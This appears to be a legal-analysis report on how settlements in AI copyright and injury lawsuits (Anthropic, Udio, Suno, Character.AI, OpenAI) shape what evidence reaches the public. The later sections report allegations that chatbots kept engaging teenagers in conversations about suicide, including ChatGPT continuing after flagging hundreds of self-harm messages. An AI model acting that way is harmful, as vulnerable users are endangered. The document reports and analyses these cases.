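Universal Music Publishing Group, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic in October 2023 over about 500 songs and again in January 2026 over more than 20,000 works, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Now Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic* (2026). The second suit included a piracy claim that the publishers could not add to the first, according to Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers File Fresh Anthropic AI Suit With Piracy Claim* (2026). Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sued Anthropic on August 28, 2026, about five weeks after the *Bartz* settlement received final approval. Both 2026 suits name Mann and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as defendants alongside the company.

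The *Bartz* release does not appear to block Sony and Warner Chappell's claims. It covers listed books, whereas they are suing as owners of songs whose lyrics and sheet music appeared in the pirated books. Anthropic may still argue that some of these claims overlap with the release. But the publishers also complain about lyrics that Anthropic took from websites, lyrics that Claude reproduces in its answers, and models released well after August 2025, such as Claude Opus 5.

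The publishers' complaint shows how much a settled case can help the next plaintiffs. Before taking any discovery of their own, they could quote Mann calling LibGen "sketchy AF" and calling the program he had set up to pause the download if his disk filled up "a cute little libgen babysitter". They also cite an internal memo that recommended Books3 for its "high quality" while noting its doubtful legal status. These details come from the *Bartz* docket, including documents the court unsealed after the parties had settled.

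The later suits have also produced new evidence. In his answer to the January complaint, Mann admitted that he had discussed acquiring LibGen data with Amodei and other colleagues and that "Dr. Amodei approved" the download. A defendant must respond to each allegation in a complaint, so a new suit can produce an admission before discovery begins. If the *Bartz* release had covered every copyright owner whose work was in the pirated files, the publishers would have had no piracy claim for Mann to answer.

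But the public record gave the publishers only some of the facts. The *Bartz* lawyers had received the actual files, while Sony and Warner Chappell, whose lawyers include Oppenheim + Zebrak, relied on "non-confidential catalogs" of LibGen and PiLiMi to identify songbooks that Anthropic had downloaded. Protective orders normally require even a firm with several cases against one company to request the same files again in each. The publishers write that they do not yet know the full extent of the downloading or everything Anthropic did with the books.

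### Confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses

The mildest confidentiality clauses conceal only the settlement amount. Others cover all the terms, and the strictest also cover the facts of the dispute and any documents the parties exchanged. A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of the other side and can apply even to true statements. Some agreements fix a sum that a party must pay for each breach, which makes people cautious about saying anything that might count as one.

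The *Bartz* settlement has no clause that stops the authors from talking about the evidence or criticizing Anthropic's conduct. The closest is a promise by both sides not to claim that the other sued or defended itself in bad faith or without a reasonable basis. Some information does stay private, but none of it concerns how Anthropic trained its models. The parties agreed to keep some administrative matters confidential, such as class members' contact details and disputes between authors and publishers over who owns a book. The public copy of the agreement also leaves blank the number of withdrawn books that would have let Anthropic cancel the deal.

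The protective order remains in force after the settlement, so the authors' side must still stay silent about a great deal. Martínez-Olguín specified that the release does not cover claims to enforce that order, so Anthropic can still go to court if someone leaks its protected documents. Plaintiffs normally cannot see documents marked "attorneys' eyes only", so even an author who is free to speak may have little to reveal.

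A confidentiality clause matters most for information that a protective order does not cover. Before suing, a newspaper may have run thousands of prompts through a chatbot to measure how often the chatbot reproduced articles. Those results belong to the newspaper. Unless it promises not to, it can publish them, along with what it was paid, what it licensed and what it thinks of the developer's conduct. A confidentiality clause could therefore keep useful evidence about a model from the public even if the developer had never handed over any documents.

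The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, also forbid lawyers to reveal information about a client's case without the client's consent, with limited exceptions. A client who agrees to stay silent will normally expect the lawyer to do the same. But the rules don't let lawyers accept a settlement that restricts their right to practice, so a developer can't pay a plaintiff's lawyer to promise never to sue it again. Applying this rule in 2000, the association's ethics committee concluded that a settlement may forbid a lawyer to disclose what she learned, but may not forbid her to use it for later clients against the same opponent. The protective order still limits her use of the documents themselves, but she will know which employees to question and which files to request.

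### What a confidentiality clause cannot block

A private contract does not excuse anyone from a valid subpoena (an order to testify or produce documents). If a remaining plaintiff subpoenas an author who has settled, the author generally has to answer. Many confidentiality clauses explicitly allow this and require only that the author notify the developer first, so that it can object. Other plaintiffs can also demand the original documents from the developer, regardless of its earlier settlements. These routes give the public limited access, because a subpoena requires a live case or investigation, and the answer usually goes to lawyers bound by another protective order.

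A settlement also cannot stop people from reporting wrongdoing to the authorities. The Securities and Exchange Commission forbids using a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from telling its staff about possible violations of securities law, such as misleading investors about legal risks. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who disclose a trade secret to a government official in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of law. Material under a protective order is harder to share because a judge's order restricts it, not just a contract. A lawyer would normally ask the judge before sending such material to a regulator.

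Regulators can also investigate a developer without help from anyone who has settled, though they first need a reason to look. When a class action settles, they at least learn that a dispute exists, because the parties must notify federal and state officials. A private settlement of an ordinary copyright suit requires no such notice. In October 2025 Alsup noted that regulators had been told about the *Bartz* class settlement and had so far not gotten involved.

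A confidentiality clause binds only the parties who agree to it. Reporters can still quote what is already on the public docket, and other plaintiffs can base new complaints on it, as Sony and Warner Chappell did.

### Destroying the pirated books

The *Bartz* agreement requires Anthropic to destroy the original files it downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi and any copies that came from them. Anthropic may keep the scans of books it bought and any copies made from those. It had 30 days from final judgment, until August 19, 2026, to destroy the files and certify in writing to the class's lawyers that it had done so. It does not have to delete anything that a court order or legal duty requires it to preserve.

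The authors benefited from the destruction of the copies. Copyright law lets courts order that infringing copies be destroyed. Anthropic had said it intended to keep its library "forever", and it would have been odd for a payment for past copying to let it keep the books. Both judges counted destruction among the settlement's benefits, and the Authors Guild stressed it in its announcement. Some objectors went further and wanted Anthropic to delete its models or stop training on scanned books. Martínez-Olguín replied that such requests went beyond the scope of the settlement. None of the requests she describes was for a public archive of the evidence.

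Researchers and later plaintiffs have a different interest in the files, but their loss would be smaller than it sounds because LibGen's and PiLiMi's catalogs remain available and other people hold copies of the books. The clause applies to books, not to emails, download logs or records of training runs, but it does not require Anthropic to keep those records either.

The files would be most useful for tracing text back to its source. Suppose Anthropic had both a pirated copy and a purchased scan of the same novel, and the novel turned up in a training dataset. An expert could look for errors that the training text shared with one of the copies, such as a misread word or a missing page, to work out which copy Anthropic had used. Without the pirated files, the expert would have to find copies elsewhere and show that they matched the ones Anthropic had downloaded.

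The exception for legal duties may have postponed the destruction. Companies must preserve evidence relevant to a current or reasonably expected lawsuit, and a judge can punish them for losing it. When *Bartz* reached final judgment, Universal and Concord were already suing over the same downloads, so Anthropic probably had to keep at least some of the files. Sony and Warner Chappell allege that it still had them in late August, nine days after the 30-day period ended. They cite Alsup's 2025 findings, which can't show what Anthropic did a year later.

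The agreement does not ensure that outsiders can see or check Anthropic's certification. Anthropic has to send it to the class's lawyers but does not have to file it with the court, and the agreement gives nobody the right to inspect Anthropic's servers. If the remaining plaintiffs also settle, the duty to preserve the files for their suits will end. A series of settlements can therefore allow a developer to delete evidence that no single settlement would have allowed it to delete.

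### Anthropic's statement about its commercial models

In the agreement, Anthropic also "represents" that no part of the LibGen or PiLiMi datasets of pirated books was in the training corpus of any of its commercially released large language models. Lieff Cabraser, one of the two firms that represented the class, used a stronger word in *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), which says that Anthropic "certifies" this. The only written certification in the agreement itself concerns the deletion of files. A representation is a statement of fact in a contract, and if it is false the other side may have a legal remedy. But this one is not sworn testimony, and the agreement includes no evidence for it.

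Its wording is also narrow. It covers two datasets, LibGen and PiLiMi, but not Books3. It is also limited to models that Anthropic had released commercially by September 2025, which excludes research models and later releases. These limits may explain how it fits with Alsup's statement that Anthropic had copied some of its pirated books to train language models, since both can be true if the models trained on LibGen and PiLiMi books were never released commercially.

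Sony and Warner Chappell argue that Anthropic's statement depends on how the company defines training. They allege that Anthropic trained at least one commercial Claude model on synthetic data, meaning text generated by another model, and that this other model was trained on LibGen or PiLiMi books. They also allege that Anthropic used feedback from such a model in training a commercial Claude model. If they are right, the pirated books could have influenced a product without appearing in its training corpus, and Anthropic's statement could still be literally true. The publishers cite no document for either allegation, and no court has ruled on them.

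Testing the statement would require the training datasets for each commercial model, the pirated files or good substitutes for them, and records of which models had produced synthetic data for others. The owners of the listed books received Anthropic's assurance but gave up the claims that would have let them look for this evidence. Sony and Warner Chappell, which received no assurance, can demand the records if their suit survives long enough.

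## When some plaintiffs settle and others go on: the Udio and Suno music cases

In June 2024 the three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued the startups Udio in New York and Suno in Boston. Both sell models that turn a written description into a song, and the labels accused them of copying recordings to train the models. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025 and Warner in November, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge vacates order that sealed Udio's 'confidential' data*. Warner also settled with Suno that November. Sony is still suing both startups, and Universal is still suing Suno.

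Universal made much the same claims against two similar companies, then settled with one and kept suing the other. This allows an unusually close comparison between settling and litigating. The comparison is imperfect because each case has its own judge and timetable, and at least one major label is still suing each startup.

| | Udio | Suno |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Alvin Hellerstein, New York | F. Dennis Saylor, Boston |
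| Labels that settled in 2025 | Universal, Warner | Warner |
| Labels still suing | Sony | Sony, Universal |
| Recordings in the first suit | 333 | 560 |
| Recordings the labels tried to add | 30,442 | 61,026 |
| Recordings in the second suit | 30,117 | 60,202 |
| Company's public description of its training data | "massive amounts of data" | "tens of millions" of recordings |

In the settlements, the labels also licensed music for new models. The companies announced the deals in press releases but did not publish the agreements. Warner and Udio promised a platform built on models "trained on licensed and authorized music", according to Bloomberg Law's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio* (2025). Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings* reports that Udio has since signed licenses with others, including a trade association of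 music publishers, and that Sony is the only major music company without a Udio deal.

### What the labels found in the training data

When the labels first sued, they could only guess which recordings the startups had copied. In the Suno case, they named 560 recordings as examples because Suno would not say what it had trained on, according to *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) from PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright cases. Suno later let the labels' side examine its training data under an inspection protocol.

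The labels used Audible Magic to count how many of their recordings were in the training data. Audible Magic, which already had the labels' recordings, identifies a recording by its acoustic fingerprint, a compact summary of its sound that software can compare with a large catalog. Udio's data produced hundreds of thousands of matches. Sony chose 30,442 recordings to add to its suit, and Wieduwilt's *Sony Music expands Udio lawsuit* quotes Sony as calling these "only a fraction" of what it had identified. In the Suno case, Sony and Universal chose 61,026 recordings, which they called "only a small fraction" of the matches, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future*.

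In May 2026, the labels asked both courts to let them add these recordings. At up to $150,000 per work, this would have raised Suno's maximum exposure from about $84 million to more than $9 billion. Both judges refused. Hellerstein wrote in late June that adding so many works so close to the end of document discovery would "materially alter the scope of the case". On August 18, Saylor wrote that Suno was entitled to a timely ruling on fair use. He suggested that the labels bring a separate suit, which they did on September 18. Sony had already sued Udio again in July, as Moon reported in *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio* (2026).

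Despite the refusals, the public can see which recordings the labels found. An exhibit to the second Suno complaint lists all 60,202, and Suno had told the court in May that it would not try to seal the identity of the works. A musician on a Sony or Universal label can therefore look for her own recordings, much as authors can search the list of books in the *Bartz* settlement. The list is still the labels' allegation, and no court has ruled on any entry.

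But only companies that are still suing have compiled such lists. Universal has named recordings it found in Suno's data but has published no equivalent list for Udio, with which it settled. Warner has published none for either company. This is the clearest loss of information traceable to a settlement in the two cases. The loss may be smaller than it looks, since even Sony named only a fraction of its matches, and a recording's absence from Sony's list does not show that Udio didn't train on it.

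The second suits may produce little new evidence for some time. On October 30 Suno asked Saylor to pause the new case against it until he rules on fair use in the first. PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that Suno considers the claims and facts the same in both cases and says it is preserving relevant data. Also on October 30, Saylor postponed the deadline for summary judgment motions in the first case to June 22, 2027.

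### The admissions about YouTube

Suno said in its first answer, in August 2024, that its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet, but it did not name its sources. 404 Media's *AI Music Generator Suno Admits It Was Trained on 'Essentially All Music'* reported the statement more than a year before any label settled.

The labels' lawyers learned of one in May 2025, when Suno told them during discovery that it had downloaded audio from YouTube with free software such as YT-DLP, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*. In September 2025 the labels asked to add a claim for "stream ripping", which means saving streamed audio as a file by getting around a site's protections. They argue that YouTube hides the address of each audio file with an encryption measure called a rolling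 cipher, and that bypassing it violates section 1201 of US copyright law. Suno replied that the section protects only controls on access, and that anyone can watch a YouTube video.

Both judges let stream-ripping claims go ahead, Hellerstein in April 2026 and Saylor in August, without deciding whether YouTube's measures are the kind the law protects. Deciding that requires evidence on how the cipher and the downloading tools work, so the labels have another reason to ask for technical details. Saylor kept discovery on the claim open until November 20.

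The startups have since confirmed the downloading in public filings. In April 2026 Udio admitted that it had "obtained audio data from YouTube for use as training data" and had used YT-DLP for some of it. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno admits it obtained YouTube audio to train its AI* reports a similar admission in Suno's answer to the labels' amended complaint. Suno repeated it on October 20 in its answer to the second suit, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). Neither company concedes that it broke the law, and both argue that their training was fair use.

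Other plaintiffs are already using the admissions. When the music publisher Reservoir sued Suno on October 21 over 1,050 compositions, it cited one of Suno's answers, according to PayAuthors' *Reservoir also sues Suno over 1,050 compositions* (2026).

### The fight over two numbers

The labels' May 2026 filings also included the total number of audio files that the labels say each startup used for training, but both totals are blank in the public versions.

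In the Suno case, the labels redacted the figure themselves, which left Suno to justify keeping it secret. On the day they filed, a reporter for the news site Inner City Press wrote to Saylor to object. In *Press Opposition to Impoundment of Dkt. 230* (2026), the reporter asked him to open the papers or make Suno show "good cause" for secrecy. (Impoundment is the Massachusetts federal courts' word for sealing.) Saylor ordered Suno to respond to the letter's points by May 29, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Suno seeks impoundment of total number of audio files* (2026).

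In its response, Suno (2026) argued that rivals who knew the total could "replicate and benchmark against Suno's models" and work out parts of its development process. It also argued that the total hardly mattered to the case, because the labels were suing over particular recordings. It accused the reporter of falsely claiming that the sealed passages covered what music Suno had used, when they contained only a number. The reporter had seen only the redacted version and so could hardly have known this. Outsiders who challenge sealing often have to argue about documents they cannot read.

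The labels did not oppose the sealing at first, but they did on June 5. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Impoundment* (2026), they pointed out that Suno had conceded that the figure did not identify any recording or show how Suno had used it. Suno had also left the word "millions" unredacted elsewhere in the same papers. The labels also wanted to unseal the number of their own recordings that Audible Magic had matched, which Suno had asked the court to redact without giving a reason. They had reserved the right to contest sealing, so they might have done this without the reporter's letter.

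In New York, Hellerstein first granted Udio's request to seal its total, then vacated his order on June 3 and told the parties to brief the question. Udio (2026) made much the same argument as Suno. Sony's response, *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Udio's Motion* (2026), notes that Udio had mistakenly asked to seal the number of matches and was withdrawing that part of its request.

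The reporter's challenge was still pending in mid-June, according to Inner City Press' *Battle for Open Courts Extends to Maryland Criminal Case* (2026). Neither judge appears to have ruled publicly on the totals by early December. The judges' refusals to add more recordings may have made the totals harder to unseal, because under a ruling Suno had cited, the public has less interest in a proposed complaint that the court rejects. The totals could come up again at summary judgment, when the presumption of public access is stronger.

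The startups' case for secrecy looks weak, because a rival would learn little from the total number of recordings without knowing what kinds of music they included or how the startup had filtered and used them. The judge in *Bartz* unsealed a comparable count, the number of words in Anthropic's training data. But that count was out of date, and the judges in both music cases had previously sealed other details about training data. The public loses more from the redaction in Udio's case, because Suno has at least admitted to "tens of millions" of recordings. Both numbers are secret even though neither suit has ended in a settlement.

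### The Warner–Suno agreement

Universal and Sony also tried to obtain Suno's agreement with Warner. Magistrate Judge Paul Levenson, who handles discovery disputes in the case, denied the request on April 6. Levenson's *Order Regarding Discovery Disputes* (2026) called the relevance of the agreement "marginal" and the risk of "chilling settlements" high. He was concerned that companies would be less willing to settle with one plaintiff if the others could see the terms.

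Levenson also mentioned Rule 408 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which bars parties from using a settlement to prove or disprove the validity or amount of a disputed claim. He acknowledged that the rule is "not an absolute bar" to discovery, but he thought settlements reveal little about the market for intellectual property. A company may pay more than the music is worth to avoid a trial, or a label may accept less because it fears losing.

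The labels want the agreement mainly because Suno argues in its fair use defense that there is no viable market for licensing recordings as training data. A license from Warner would be evidence that such a market exists.

On April 20 UMG Recordings, Capitol Records and Sony Music Entertainment asked Judge Saylor to overturn the ruling. Their *Plaintiffs' Objection to the Magistrate Judge's April 6, 2026 Discovery Ruling* (2026) argued that Levenson had mistaken a license for a mere settlement of past claims. Suno's press release had called the deal "a new partnership" and had not mentioned the claims. Warner had announced that Suno would retire its current models and replace them with "more advanced and licensed models". Suno's own *Defendant's Unopposed Motion for Leave to File a Response* (2026) also refers to a "commercial agreement with Warner".

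They also argued that Rule 408 limits what a party can use at trial, not what it can obtain in discovery. They asked for one document, which Suno could restrict to outside lawyers, and offered to discuss redacting terms that concerned only past claims. If Saylor would not order Suno to produce it, they wanted him to bar Suno from arguing that no licensing market existed.

Suno replied on May 4 that the labels wanted a "blueprint" of the terms on which it had settled claims identical to theirs, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno fights to keep Warner Music settlement terms away*. Suno also argued that Rule 408 would prevent the labels from using the agreement to prove damages. Saylor does not appear to have ruled publicly on the objection by early December.

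The labels are right about what Rule 408 covers, but that may not be enough to overturn the order. Judges can refuse requests for evidence that matters too little to justify the burden or harm of producing it, and Levenson relied on that kind of balancing. The license's existence is already public, so the labels can point to it without seeing it. If they saw it, they would learn the price, which the lawsuit may have distorted, and how far Suno was willing to go in a settlement.

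Their argument is stronger for terms about future training. The agreement may specify which recordings Suno can use, what it must do with its older models, and whether it must remove the influence of unlicensed music. The labels say that Suno has produced no evidence about its plan to retire the older models. Levenson could have ordered Suno to produce these terms with the price redacted, which would have hidden most of what a rival plaintiff could exploit in negotiations. He left open a separate request about how Suno had used recordings to develop newer models, because he thought the request appeared relevant.

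The ruling also affects the two sides unequally. Universal and Sony have agreed to give Suno all their signed licenses for AI training, along with their correspondence with the companies that signed. Suno can therefore use the labels' deals to study the licensing market, but the labels cannot see the one license Suno negotiated with Warner, their former co-plaintiff. They could subpoena Warner, but Levenson's reasons for refusing would also apply to a subpoena.

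Even if the labels obtain the agreement, the protective order will keep it from the public unless they file excerpts, which Suno would probably ask the court to seal. For now, outsiders depend on what Suno and Warner choose to announce. *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (Boisvert, 2026) reports that Suno was training on licensed music under the deal by September 2026. The remaining labels dispute that its newest models are free of unlicensed music, alleging that Suno found a roundabout way to train version 6 on it (Campbell, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*, 2026). Nobody has proved that allegation, but if no plaintiffs were still in court, probably nobody would test Suno's account.

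### The musicians' suit over settlement money

A dispute over who gets the money might make some of the settlement terms public. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, a union, sued Warner and Universal over money from their AI settlements, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026). To work out what musicians are owed, a court would probably need to know how much the startups paid and what they paid for. A payment for past copying might have to be divided differently from a fee for future training.

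Rule 408 should be less of an obstacle here than in the Suno case. The union would use the settlements to show how much the labels received, rather than to prove that Suno or Udio infringed. The concern about helping a rival plaintiff negotiate is also weaker, because the union is suing the labels, not the startups.

Even so, the suit is unlikely to reveal much about how the startups trained their original models. A license might list the recordings it covers and the permitted uses, but it wouldn't have to list what Suno had downloaded in 2023. The labels can also ask for a protective order or settle with the union.

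### If every label had settled in 2025

If Sony had settled with both startups in November 2025, and Universal with Suno, Suno's admission that it had trained on tens of millions of recordings would still have been public, as would the labels' allegation of stream ripping. But the public would not have the lists of recordings from the second suits, or the companies' later confirmations in those cases that they had used YouTube. It also would not know that two sealed totals existed.

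Suno's use of YouTube would probably have come out anyway. According to 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer and Genius*, a hacker got into the company's code in November 2025 and later shared data about its training libraries with reporters. ArtistDirect's *Suno AI Scraped Over Two Million Songs in 2023-24 Hack* (2026) lists 2,013,545 clips from YouTube Music, totaling 113,879 hours, as well as 62,117 hours from the stock media library Pond5 and smaller amounts from Genius and Deezer. Suno replied that the code was outdated and no longer in use.

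This breakdown by source is more detailed than the court filings described above, but it is probably incomplete. The YouTube Music clips average about 3.4 minutes, and ten million recordings of that length would last more than 560,000 hours, while the four sources total only about 206,000. The leaked code also cannot show which files Suno used to train a particular model. Suno could be required to identify them in discovery, and it would have to stand by its answer in court.

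Other plaintiffs would also have kept suing Suno. MLex's *Suno narrows AI music claims in US* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Saylor let most copyright claims in another suit against the company go ahead. The country artist Tony Justice has a proposed class action with a stream-ripping claim, and the singer Jason Isbell and other musicians have filed another, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*. In Germany, GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and songwriters, largely won its case against Suno in a Munich court on July 31, according to the law firm CMS. These plaintiffs could have asked Suno where it got its music, though probably later than the major labels did and with smaller budgets. They would also have had less reason to search the training data for the labels' catalogs, which they do not own.

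Sony's decision to continue probably mattered more in the Udio case. The leaked code was Suno's, so the public could not have learned Udio's sources from it. Udio made its admission about YouTube in April 2026, after Universal and Warner had left the case. If Sony had left with them, the public would have known much less about Udio's sources unless another plaintiff had pursued the same questions.

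Yet *Bartz*, which settled, has so far put far more evidence on the public record about what employees knew and intended than the filings in either music case. The authors and Anthropic argued fair use before settling, so internal messages and planning documents were already in the court file. The only such evidence in Levenson's order is one phrase, where he let the labels look for documents that contrast "legal" ways of gathering data with "scraping like via You Tube". The documents themselves remain with the lawyers. If Universal and Sony settle with Suno before summary judgment motions are due in June 2027, most of that evidence may never reach the court file.

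## Safety practices: what copyright suits reveal and what injury suits settle away

The lawsuits described so far have mostly shown what developers copied. A lawsuit could also show how a developer tested a model before releasing it, what its safeguards were supposed to stop, and whether employees warned that the safeguards would fail. These safety practices come up in copyright suits only where they relate to copying, but they are the central issue in suits over deaths and injuries linked to chatbots. Some of the families who brought those suits have already settled.

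### What copyright plaintiffs have reason to ask

| Practice | Why it matters in a copyright suit | What it could show about safety |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering (leaving some files out of the training data) | Whether the developer could have left out pirated works | Whether it also removed private or dangerous material |
| Deduplication (removing repeated copies) | Models are more likely to memorize text they see many times | How likely a model is to repeat personal information |
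| Tests for memorized text | How much of a book the model can reproduce | How much private text it can reproduce |
| Output guardrails (safeguards that block certain answers) | Whether the developer knew of infringing answers and tried to stop them | How well it can block an answer when it wants to |
| Internal warnings | Whether infringement was willful, which can raise damages | How managers respond when employees object |

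A music publisher suing Anthropic can ask how the company stops Claude from reproducing lyrics, but it would have trouble getting documents on whether Claude gives dangerous medical advice, because that has no bearing on its claims. Judges also refuse requests much closer to the dispute. Law360's *Judge Denies OpenAI's Bid For Discovery In Meta's IP Fight* reports that the judge in the authors' California case against OpenAI rejected their request to add a former OpenAI manager, apparently to the list of people whose files the company had to search.

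### Guardrails and memorized text in the copyright cases

A partial settlement in *Concord v. Anthropic* put one safety measure on the public record. The publishers had asked the court to order Anthropic to stop Claude from reproducing their lyrics. Anthropic agreed to keep its existing guardrails and apply them to new models, and Judge Eumi Lee approved the agreement in January 2025. If the publishers report a failure, Anthropic must investigate and reply in detail, but it may reply that it does not intend to address the problem. The agreement is enforceable, but it does not explain how the guardrails work or how often they fail.

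The publishers later used the guardrails against Anthropic, arguing that it would not have built them unless it knew users were asking for lyrics. In October 2025 Lee let the publishers' claims over users' infringement go ahead. A developer might conclude that it should write down less about its safeguards, though it would still need evidence of them to defend itself.

The New York Times attached to its complaint 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages from the newspaper's articles. OpenAI called such "regurgitation" a rare bug and accused the newspaper of making tens of thousands of attempts to produce the examples. Because the Times ran these tests itself, the public learned about them without any discovery.

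The authors suing OpenAI also claim that ChatGPT's answers infringe their copyrights. Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss that claim in October 2025, relying on two outputs about George R.R. Martin's novels, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025). The ruling gives the authors a reason to ask what OpenAI did to prevent such answers. If the suit concerned only the downloading of books, OpenAI could more easily argue that its guardrails were irrelevant.

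Test results can become public when a judge relies on them. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria wrote in his summary judgment ruling that Meta had trained its Llama models not to repeat certain text. Meta's expert used prompts designed to extract memorized passages and got no more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. This result helps show whether Llama could replace a novel, but not whether it would repeat a medical record that appeared many times in its training data.

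The lawyers hold far more material useful for studying safety. Judge van Keulen ordered Anthropic to produce a sample of five million exchanges with Claude, and OpenAI had to give the newspapers 20 million ChatGPT logs. Few outsiders have had access to so many real conversations. An expert could search them for dangerous instructions or encouragement of self-harm, but the protective orders allow the lawyers to use them only for the copyright cases. The public also cannot see the detailed usage figures that van Keulen sealed in *Concord* or the executives' comments that the parties redacted from the September 2026 briefs in the OpenAI cases.

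The internal warnings that copyright suits have made public are mostly about legal risk. When Anthropic's Ben Mann called LibGen "sketchy AF", he was worried about where the books came from. His remark is evidence of how the company handled a legal doubt, but only weak evidence of how it handles a warning that a model might hurt someone.

### How the Character.AI cases ended

Character.AI ran an app where users talked to chatbots playing characters, many of them created by other users. In February 2024, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after long conversations with one of the chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts that she also sued the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had recently rehired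 both men as part of a $2.7 billion deal.

Garcia also alleged that the founders had left Google because Google considered their chatbot technology too risky to release, and that Character.AI used children's conversations to train its models. An injury suit can therefore reach training data too, including data that no copyright owner has reason to ask about. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed, including claims against Google, and set the trial for November 2026.

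Garcia's case did not go to trial. On January 7, 2026, the parties told the court that they had agreed to "a mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims between them", Dawn reported. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) also describes the agreement as one "in principle". The defendants settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC17 News. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or show good cause to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

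The parties did not disclose the terms when they announced the deal. About a week later, Character.AI and the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represented the families, issued a joint statement promising to keep working together on safety for young people. The public could not tell from the statement how much the companies had paid or whether they had promised to change anything. Some of the settlements still needed court approval. When a plaintiff is a child, a judge usually checks that the settlement is fair to the child, and courts often let the parties keep the amount private. Unlike the approval of a class settlement, this review is not meant to inform thousands of absent claimants.

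It is unclear how far discovery had gone. Eight months earlier, the defendants had failed to get the main case dismissed, so the plaintiffs had time to obtain documents, but the trial was still ten months away. The families' lawyers had learned enough to help with later cases. In a November 2025 memorandum, published with the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), they wrote that the first suit against OpenAI "built in large part on the Character.AI case findings and claims". "Findings" may refer to their own investigation as well as discovery, since a protective order would normally stop them from reusing the companies' documents.

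The settlements left some basic questions about the product without a tested answer:

- How did Character.AI test its chatbots with minors before it let them use the app?
- Did employees recommend stronger age checks or an earlier end to conversations about suicide, and who decided against them?
- What had Google's own safety reviews found about the underlying technology?
- Did the company train later models on children's conversations, and could it remove their influence?

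In November 2025, before it settled, Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters. The change protected some children, but regulators and other developers did not learn from it what the company had known about the risk.

The company announced on October 12, 2026, that it had entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy and wanted to sell itself, as Harrison Dupré reported. Bankruptcy generally pauses private suits against a company. It could also reveal some details of its settlements, because a bankrupt company must list its recent payments and its creditors, who would include anyone still owed settlement money. The company can ask the court to seal commercially sensitive entries, however. Records of how it designed and tested its chatbots would probably go to the buyer, which would have little reason to publish them.

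### *Raine* and the private suits against OpenAI

On August 26, 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content while ChatGPT kept talking to him.

The Raines also argue in their complaint that ChatGPT automatically refuses requests for song lyrics and film scripts but kept talking to Adam after he had described suicide attempts, PPC Land reports. They allege that OpenAI had technology to block such conversations and chose not to use it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Evidence from a copyright suit about how OpenAI built its guardrails could therefore matter to a family suing over a death. A program can compare an answer with a known lyric more easily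 than it can judge whether someone is in danger. Internal documents could show whether that difficulty was the reason for OpenAI's choice.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In its response that November, it argued that he had shown signs of suicide risk for years before using the chatbot and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It filed the full transcripts under seal because they were sensitive, so the public has each side's count but cannot check it against the conversations. Even the transcripts would not show how OpenAI decided when a flag should end a chat, or what its tests had predicted.

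On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to put 12 suits against OpenAI, including *Raine*, before a single judge. OpenAI supported the petition and the Raines opposed it. Murphy also barred discovery motions until the court system had assigned that judge. By December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

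Coordinating the cases could help or hinder what the public learns. In their memorandum, the lawyers for the other families estimated that eight cases would require testimony from at least 20 company employees and terabytes of records. Sharing the work makes such a large investigation more affordable, and if one family settles, the others can still use what the lawyers have collected. But the lawyers also argued that coordination would make it easier to settle all the cases at once. Such a settlement would end most of the private discovery into ChatGPT's safety before a jury had heard any of the evidence.

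It would not necessarily end every case. Courthouse News reports that a federal suit over the death of Stein-Erik Soelberg is going ahead separately, because Judge Richard Seeborg found that the state cases did not require him to pause or dismiss it.

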